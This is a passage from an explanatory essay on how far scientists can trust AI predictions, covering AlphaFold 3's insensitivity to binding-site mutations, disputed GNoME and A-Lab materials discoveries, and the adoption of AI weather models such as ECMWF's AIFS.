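AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, and several rivals predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules that bind to it, which is called co-folding. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of small molecules within 2 Å of the right position without being given the binding site, compared with 38 per cent for the previous best method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether the new systems could also predict when a molecule should not bind.

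The researchers started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. The researchers altered the eleven residues around ATP in three ways. First, they replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP. Second, they replaced all eleven with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the binding pocket. Third, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

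With glycine, AlphaFold 3 and three other systems still put ATP in the pocket in much the same position. With phenylalanine, some of them moved it, but two left it entirely inside the pocket that should have been full. Several predictions had atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible. The researchers then repeated the alterations on 285 protein complexes with AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in the same place.

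The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in physics simulations by Masters and colleagues, ATP was still in the pocket 42 per cent of the time with glycine, compared with 61 per cent with the normal enzyme. With either of the other alterations, ATP was never in the pocket. These simulations are not laboratory measurements, but they agree with what a chemist would expect of a blocked pocket.

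AlphaFold 3 often failed even when its confidence score was high. Among complexes with a score above 80, it kept the molecule in its original position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases after the alterations, compared with 78 per cent before. The scores' good record on natural proteins did not extend to altered ones.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the prediction barely changes because the network receives almost the same evolutionary evidence. The systems look up related sequences and known structures, and a protein with eleven altered residues still has the same relatives.

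*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports the same tendency in whole proteins. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick altered up to 70 per cent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing changes that should disrupt the structure. With 40 per cent altered, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20 per cent altered, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. ESMFold, which works from a single sequence without looking up related ones, changed its predictions after far fewer alterations.

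This study compared each prediction with the system's own prediction for the unaltered protein, so it does not show what the altered proteins would really look like. Natural relatives can keep the same fold even when most of their residues differ, although natural selection has removed the changes that would have destroyed it. Feldman and colleagues think AlphaFold may rely heavily on memorised structures. But proteins with close relatives in the training data behaved no differently from those without, and ESMFold was more sensitive. The shared evolutionary evidence may therefore explain the results better.

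For ordinary single proteins, there is little left to gain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions even helped an assessor to suggest corrections to three experimental structures. Results were weaker elsewhere:

- Complexes of several proteins were mostly good, but those between antibodies and their targets remained difficult.
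- Without a similar known structure to copy, almost all predictions for RNA were poor.
- For small molecules bound to well-studied drug targets, roughly half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were accurate enough for a chemist deciding what to make next. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were very unsuccessful.

Confidence scores were also less reliable for the interfaces between proteins. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) converted AlphaFold's interface scores into probabilities that an interface meets a set standard of quality. If the calibration is good, about 80 per cent of the interfaces given a probability of 0.8 will meet the standard, at least for complexes like those used in the calibration. Such a probability is more useful than a raw score to someone planning experiments.

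The most recent CASP results appeared in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines and selects the best of their candidate structures. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores, so it is unclear how much progress has been made on the harder problems.

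General-purpose AI agents have started to predict protein structures too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that they did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Without an outside check, then, a biologist has little reason to prefer an agent's good structures to its bad ones.

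### How databases keep predictions and experiments apart

The institutions that distribute protein structures clearly distinguish predictions from experimental structures. The RCSB PDB, the main American website for the Protein Data Bank, offers both, but its searches leave out computed models unless the user opts in, according to RCSB PDB's *Help*. A dark blue flask marks each experimental structure, and a cyan computer marks each computed model, which also comes with its pLDDT. The site recommends using an experimental structure whenever one exists, according to the University of Texas' *molviz education*.

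Keeping predictions separate from experimental structures also protects future tests. If predictions entered the archive as though they were experiments, developers would train new systems on the old systems' mistakes, and assessors might then count agreement with those mistakes as success. Further comparison with the archive could not reveal the mistakes, because the archive and the new systems would share them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own predictions, but CASP tested the result against new experiments.

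The line between predicted and experimental structures is less sharp in practice, because crystallographers now often use predictions to help solve them, as Lupas's team did with the receptor. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that the two main crystallography software packages convert pLDDT into an estimate of error when they import a prediction, so that less certain parts are given less weight. The X-ray data then provide a check, since a wrong model will usually fit them badly.

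In the terms of the flood example, biologists have adopted AlphaFold's structures as hypotheses, and as tools where an experiment will catch the errors. The evidence supports both uses for natural proteins, for which users can look up error rates. It does not support using a confident prediction as a premise for drug design without further testing, especially when someone has altered the protein.

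Biologists could adopt the structures this quickly because AlphaFold describes them with atoms and coordinates, a framework humans devised, so biologists already knew how to find errors. They can also do this without DeepMind's help. The company has since dissolved the AlphaFold team (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, 2026), but the database and prediction server remain available, and any laboratory that can crystallise a protein can still test their predictions.

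## Machine-discovered materials: GNoME and the A-Lab

Chemists can test a predicted crystal in the laboratory, much as biologists can test a predicted protein. In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers that seemed to show machines discovering materials far faster than chemists could. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. By 2026 the A-Lab team had reduced its count to 36 and no longer claimed that the compounds were new to science.

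### Stability and the convex hull

To predict whether a crystal is stable, researchers first calculate the energy of its atoms in a proposed arrangement, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for working out how electrons behave. They then subtract the energy of the same atoms as pure elements to get the formation energy. If the formation energy is negative, the elements release energy when they combine.

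A compound with a negative formation energy can still break down, because its atoms might release even more energy by forming other compounds. Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and that a program proposes AB₃ at −180 meV. The four atoms in AB₃ could instead form one unit of AB, with two atoms of B left over. This mixture averages

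(2 × (−400) + 2 × 0) / 4 = −200 meV per atom,

which is 20 meV lower than AB₃, so AB₃ should break down.

A plot of each compound's formation energy against its proportion of B lets us compare all the alternatives at once. The convex hull is the path of a string stretched beneath the points from pure A to pure B. Compounds on the hull are stable according to the calculation, and any other compound's height above the string is its energy above the hull.

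If AB₃ had come out at −230 meV, it would have been 30 meV below the old hull and part of a new one. But if someone later proposed AB₂ at −320 meV, AB₃ could split into AB₂ and B, which average (3 × (−320) + 0) / 4 = −240 meV. AB₃ would then be 10 meV above the hull, even though its own energy had not changed. A material is therefore called "stable" when nobody has yet calculated a lower-energy alternative.

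The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a definite element in every position. In real crystals, two elements often share a set of positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. This disorder lowers the crystal's free energy, and the effect grows with temperature. When two elements share positions equally, the reduction at temperature T is kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. For two metals as similar as magnesium and nickel, this reduction can easily outweigh the energy saved by ordering.

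### How GNoME found its candidates

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of generating candidate materials. The first swapped other elements into known crystals, sometimes in only some of the positions, and produced more than a billion candidates. The second proposed chemical formulas without structures, then tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

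DFT is too slow to run on a billion crystals, so GNoME used neural networks to estimate their energies and passed only the most promising candidates to DFT. The researchers added the DFT results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds. DFT confirmed fewer than 6 per cent of the networks' selections at first and more than 80 per cent by the end. The networks' average error fell to 11 meV per atom.

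The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases. Many competed with one another, as AB₂ and AB₃ did, and 381,000 remained on the updated hull. These raised the total number of stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. GNoME's structures pushed at least 5,000 older entries off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues acknowledged that later discoveries could do the same to theirs.

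The 80 per cent success rate measures how often GNoME's fast calculations agree with slower ones. Other researchers had independently made crystals that matched 736 of GNoME's structures. These matches show that the list contains real compounds, but they don't give an experimental success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other structures chemists had tried and failed to make.

### Novelty, credibility and utility

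DeepMind announced GNoME's results under the title *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023). Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, disputed that claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. To assess whether GNoME's compounds were novel, credible and useful, they examined the first 250 entries in a selection of 2,047, then ten picked at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

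They doubted the list's credibility mainly because of disorder. One entry, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, gives three rare-earth metals their own positions in the crystal. These metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix, and the result would be an ordinary member of a family that chemists have known for decades. Separating similar elements also makes a crystal less symmetrical, and this effect appeared across the list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main database of experimental structures, only one lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1 per cent of the entries.

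Cheetham and Seshadri found a close relative in the ICSD for each of the ten random entries. This is good evidence that most of the list is not very novel, but a sample of ten could miss a large number of exceptions. If one entry in ten, or about 38,000 compounds, had no known relative, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Cheetham and Seshadri themselves expected to find some exceptions.

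More than 41,000 of GNoME's entries contain highly radioactive elements, which limits their usefulness. One of these elements is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. They still thought the underlying method was sound and most of the compositions were believable. They wanted GNoME's developers to build in more of what chemists already know, for instance that zirconium and hafnium are nearly interchangeable.

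Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool later found 1,224 pairs of identical structures in GNoME's list, according to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025), an article in the chemistry magazine *C&EN*. The group also estimated that more than 10 per cent of the stable crystals were near duplicates of known ones. Critics called for *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper. The exact duplicates involve less than 1 per cent of the entries and hardly affect the total, but the near duplicates are a bigger problem for the claim of discovery.

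### The A-Lab's loop

Even a perfect list of stable compounds would leave chemists with the work of making them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described a laboratory that could do this with little human help. It worked as follows:

1. Researchers chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Each target was on the hull or within 10 meV of it, and the ICSD did not list it. They cross-checked stability against DeepMind's data.
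2. Software trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on how chemists had made similar compounds.
3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
4. An X-ray machine measured the product, and a neural network identified the compounds in it. A second program checked the identification.
5. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab recorded a success. Otherwise, an algorithm used the results to propose another recipe.

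The identification in step 4 relies on powder diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms the layers contain. In Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit does not prove that the model is right, because a model of a different crystal may fit just as well.

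The A-Lab reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71 per cent.

### Leeman and colleagues' reanalysis

Within months, chemists at Princeton and University College London concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 reported products, including two that had needed human help. They found four kinds of error among the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and some samples had more than one.

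- In 24 cases, the predicted crystal was ordered but the data showed no sign of order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
- In 18 cases, the model fitted the data so badly that it could not support any conclusion.
- In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3 cases, other chemists had already reported the compound.

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the first and third errors arise. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak. It looks like an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years and can make in any proportion. The width of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily from 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, so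 nickel's share of the metal atoms was about

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

or one in four, as in Mg₃NiO₄. The sample had the right elements in the right proportions, but not in the predicted arrangement.

Diffraction could not settle every case. Five targets were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal. In one, the third metal was tin, which scatters X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so the ordered and disordered crystals give nearly identical patterns. Chemists had reported disordered versions in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues argued that if a known compound explains the data, there is no reason to infer a new one. This shows that the A-Lab's claim about the tin compound was unproven, though it could still be true.

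They accepted that three of the 58 targets (5 per cent) had formed as predicted, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Their own analysis relied on data they had traced from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive.

### The authors' reply and correction

The Berkeley group soon conceded that the A-Lab's analysis fell short of human standards, but maintained that the lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues replied that the lab had not proved this either.

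The team's *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, explains that the compounds were meant to be "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The team dropped one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the results. This confirmed 36 of the other 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, so the success rate is now 36 of 57, or 63 per cent. In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials", but the summary line above the article in PubMed Central still refers to 41 novel compounds.

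The two sides now disagree largely about what counts as success. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if a partly disordered version forms, because DFT databases can only list ordered structures. Under this rule, the magnesium–nickel sample is a success, but Leeman and colleagues consider it a different, known material. The looser rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can follow a recipe to produce a given composition, but much less suitable for testing whether DFT predicted a new crystal, because many of the targets were new only in their ordered arrangement.

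### MatterGen's showcase compound

The same problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers reported making one of its predicted compounds, the very hard TaCr₂O₆. Tantalum and chromium had mixed at random in the sample, so the developers described it as a disordered version of the new compound.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material was already known. In 1971, chemists reported a compound with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and MatterGen's reference data included it. The two published descriptions look different, but rotating one crystal by 90° lines up the atoms to within the measurement error.

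The compositions do differ. Tantalum makes up 33 per cent of the metal atoms in the predicted compound, with chromium making up the rest, and 50 per cent in the known one. But when Juelsholt refitted the developers' data, the figure was 43 per cent, which is closer to the known compound. The developers had assumed in their fit that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's figure may also be inaccurate, because Juelsholt had to correct for an X-ray instrument that the developers had not described.

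Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, but Juelsholt argues that a new composition in a known series of mixtures is trivial unless it has some special advantage, because otherwise anyone could discover endless compounds by changing the proportions by 1 per cent at a time. The new sample had no such advantage, as it was less resistant to compression than the known compound. This is only one example, though, and among MatterGen's other public predictions Juelsholt found no known compounds except some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

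Older methods have a similar weakness. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) found that swapping ions in known compounds produced new stable crystals more reliably than generative AI did, but many of these crystals closely resembled the known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

### The newest independent syntheses

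In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly stable. The databases use the same kind of hull calculation as GNoME, though the compounds did not come from GNoME's list. The researchers melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction.

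| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| Ordered compound at the target composition | 8 |
| Disordered version or another random mixture | 11 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Not identified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Three others were already in the literature, which the team found only in a more thorough search after choosing its targets. The remaining two were partly new. A 1974 paper had listed the composition of one without its structure, and chemists knew the other's structure type at a different composition.

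The databases often conflicted on whether a target was stable. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two of the targets, the calculated stabilities differed by about 100 meV per atom, far more than the 10 or 20 meV that can determine whether a compound counts as stable.

Better filters might help. Eleven targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted risk of disorder and were stable against small vibrations. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team chose and tested this combination of filters using the same 34 results, and one of the three new compounds lies almost exactly on the cut-off for disorder, so the filters need a test on fresh targets.

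Success also varies greatly with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood family, many of them far below the hull. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none.

### How misidentifications became discoveries

The A-Lab automated prediction, synthesis and identification. The predictions assumed that each element had its own positions in the crystal, and the identification software looked for the predicted structure in the data. If a known disordered compound gave a similar pattern, the software could report that the A-Lab had made the target. By contrast, outside assessors ran a blind test of AlphaFold.

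The loop also made false successes more likely to survive than false failures. If the software missed a target, the A-Lab tried again, but if it wrongly reported one, work on that target stopped. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments on 57 targets, or about six each. Suppose that a target cannot form, and that the software wrongly finds it in 10 per cent of samples. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts is

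1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent.

More attempts generally give more chances of a false success, although real errors are not independent, since the same known compound may turn up every time.

Human review did not prevent this. When the automatic fit was poor, the A-Lab team sometimes refitted the data by hand with a disordered version of the target, and still counted a success if that version matched. They needed to ask whether a known compound would explain the data equally well. The Florida team did this by adding a disordered version of every ordered structure to its list of candidates. It used Claude to run many of the fits, but its researchers chose the final interpretations. In three cases the X-rays could not distinguish order from disorder, and the team counted none of these as successes.

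The A-Lab has also changed its methods. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), it begins identifying each sample by searching known structures with *Dara* (2025), a program that considers several explanations for each diffraction pattern. A review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), recommends adding a second, independent kind of measurement. For example, the A-Lab reported making CaNi(PO₃)₄, whose predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound without calcium. Diffraction alone could not easily show whether the calcium had gone into the crystal, but measuring the elements in individual grains would help.

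Four claims about a compound need separate evidence: that it is stable in the calculation, that someone has made it, that it is new, and that it is useful. DFT can support only the first. Showing that someone has made the compound takes measurements that rule out the alternatives, showing that it is new takes a literature search, and showing that it is useful takes a test of what it does. Not every user needs all four. A battery manufacturer wants a compound that someone can make and that works, but may not care whether it is new.

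A chemist looking for ideas can start from the first claim alone. The Florida team found about one entirely new compound for every eleven targets. That rate is good when each attempt is quick and cheap, but it would be a poor basis for planning a factory.

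## AI weather forecasts in public weather services

People find out within days whether a weather forecast was right, without having to run an experiment. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that works with 35 countries, put a neural network into routine service alongside its physics-based model. Nobody can explain in meteorological terms how the network gets from today's weather to next week's. But ECMWF had already been publishing the network's forecasts for 16 months, so anyone could compare them with the weather that followed.

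### Two ways to compute the weather

Both models start from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF makes the analysis by combining an earlier short forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and weather stations (ECMWF, 2025).

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each cell in short time steps. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows from the west, and the air is 1 °C warmer for every 100 km further west. In an hour the wind carries the air 36 km, so if nothing else heats or cools it, the temperature at a fixed point rises by 0.36 °C. The model calculates many such changes together, updates every cell and repeats. When a forecast fails, meteorologists can look for the process the model got wrong.

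ECMWF's network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), contains no such equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and returns the state six hours from now:

x(t + 6h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6h)).

The network then uses its own output as the current state, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. The states are familiar quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure, but the function f is a large set of numbers produced by training. As with AlphaFold, people defined the problem and can understand the output, but not the steps in between.

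### How AIFS entered service

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The network first learned to predict six hours ahead from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using data from 1979 to 2022. It then trained on ECMWF's routine analyses from 2016 to 2022, using its own predictions as input to forecast up to 72 hours ahead. Training took about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

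The training minimised the average squared error, which favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 40 mm of rain or to miss it. A forecast of 40 mm or of zero has an expected squared error of 800, but a forecast of 20 mm has one of only 400. The network therefore learns to predict 20 mm, although neither outcome would bring that amount. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, ECMWF's public list of faults, includes overly smooth forecasts.

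ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and made it fully operational on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support. The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), kept running beside it. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly varied forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the AI ensemble beats the physics-based ensemble on most medium-range scores.

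Moldovan and colleagues tested the single-forecast version on the weather of 2023, which was not in its training data. In the medium range in the Northern Hemisphere, it gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time over the older model, the IFS, so at best its six-day forecast was about as good as the IFS's five-day forecast. For heavy rain, above 10 mm, it predicted too few events and scored below the IFS.

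### What the physical model is still for

AIFS cannot yet do without the physical model. Its training data, ERA5, blends observations with a physics-based model, and every AIFS forecast starts from the analysis that ECMWF makes with the IFS. The IFS also gives more detail, with grid points 9 km apart, compared with 28 km for AIFS. Forecasts from both systems start from the same analysis, so an error in it can spoil both.

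This dependence has already caused forecast errors. After the launch, AIFS began forecasting blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault known at ECMWF as "rain pox". Pinnington (2026) explains in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* that the network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall, and that an update to the IFS then changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions. ECMWF corrected those conditions and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, to encourage it to learn that rain affects soil moisture and not the reverse. It released the corrected version in August 2025.

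The flood agency's q could fail in the same way after someone built a dam. But a meteorologist could see that the rain forecast was wrong, because rain is a familiar quantity.

ECMWF caught the next problem earlier, during testing. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that another IFS update raised the old network's errors in surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF retrained the network on samples of the new analyses, ran it in parallel with the existing system, and released it with the IFS update on 12 May 2026. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

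ECMWF is also trying to remove the dependence. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts directly from observations, without first producing an analysis. The centre began bringing the system into real-time use in November.

### The American weather service

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three AI systems on 17 December 2025. The first imitates NOAA's physics-based global model, and NOAA built it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than the physics-based model. The second is an AI ensemble. The third combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based ensemble, and it consistently beat both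 in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

The weaker model can improve the combination because its errors are different. Suppose that an AI forecast is typically wrong by 2 °C and a physics-based one by 2.4 °C. If the errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by

√(2² + 2.4²) / 2 ≈ 1.6 °C.

AI and physical models share some errors, so combining them improves forecasts less than it would if their errors were independent. Still, a service that switched off its physical model because it scored lower could end up with worse forecasts.

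Hurricane forecasters have adopted AI fastest. Google DeepMind has run its cyclone model live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center and other cyclone centres quickly began using it, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. By September 2026, the model was predicting storm tracks more accurately than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts for a second season, Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

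### Why a track record was enough

Four runs a day produce about 1,460 global forecasts a year, each extending up to 15 days. Consecutive forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer than 1,460 independent tests, but the track record still grows far faster than AlphaFold's did. Every real-time forecast is also a blind test, because the model's developers cannot know the outcome in advance or choose the weather it is tested on.

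Meteorologists had settled how to score forecasts long before neural networks began producing them. The Brier score, introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many days, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe, so the score is hard to game. Researchers can also compare weather centres using a 20-year-old shared archive of ensemble forecasts, described in Snell's *TIGGE at 20* (2026).

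Mistakes did less harm because forecasters had a fallback. During the rain pox episode, they could look at the IFS rainfall instead. A drug regulator, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a decision was right and cannot give the same patient both treatments.

Under these conditions, a weather service can reasonably rely on a model that it cannot explain. The case for doing so is weaker when forecasts take longer to check, as with ECMWF's AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes and ECMWF still calls experimental. The case is also weaker for events so rare that the record contains few or none of them.

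### Cyclones missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record. Nobody can test a model on a storm that has never happened, so the researchers removed strong storms from the training data and then tested the model on real ones.

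They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes comparatively little computing power to train. It is normally trained on ERA5 records from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so for one version they deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and almost all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes. As a control, they trained another version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong cyclones left in. A third version lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

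The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts were for a far weaker storm than the real one, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

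On ordinary weather, this version scored about as well as the others. Average scores can hide such a failure. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of grid points in global climate simulations, and the most violent storms cover much less. If a model's errors were the same size everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, its global average error would rise by just 0.5 per cent.

A check against the laws of physics would not have exposed the failure either. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure gradient nearly balance in a known way. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones, so checking for it would not have distinguished the faulty version from the good one.

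Versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean forecast that ocean's strong cyclones much better than the version trained without any. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained one. Training on strong winter storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressures but a different mechanism, did not help. FourCastNet could apparently apply what it had learned from similar storms in other oceans, but could not forecast strong cyclones from weak ones alone.

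The study covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the limit because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test this.

### Later tests on rare events

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain on Dubai and the surrounding area in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour average for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

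Many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, so GraphCast's forecast may not show the ability that FourCastNet lacked. The researchers retrained GraphCast with the rain from those storms capped at 30 mm, and its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. This shows that what the model learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the original forecast depended on those storms, because the capped data also taught the model that such storms bring less rain than they do.

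GraphCast underpredicted the strongest storms of this type. It predicted between 30 and 60 mm for five storms that brought at least 90 mm, even though its training data included one with 126 mm. Smoothing probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

Tests of other extremes have given mixed results. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that physics-based models predicted record-breaking heat better than AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that Zhang's test mostly compared AI forecasts of the average outcome with single runs of physics-based models. In the rain example, that is like marking down the 20 mm forecast because another model happened to predict 40 mm.

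Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using the heat records of 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction lowered the IFS figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

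The objection is convincing, and it removes much of the evidence that AI models are generally worse at extremes. It is a weaker answer to Sun's experiment. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so an unusually warm March night could qualify. Most such temperatures are probably common elsewhere in the training data.

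*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2's underlying model predicted the location of about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the IFS ensemble did. It tended to underestimate their peak winds, while the IFS stayed within 10 per cent of the reference analysis on average. Google DeepMind's specialised cyclone model, which also trained on a database of past cyclones, predicts intensity better than a leading regional physics-based model, so better data can correct at least some of the underestimation. Success with tracks is less surprising, because they depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not themselves rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but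 did worse on rare sudden turns.

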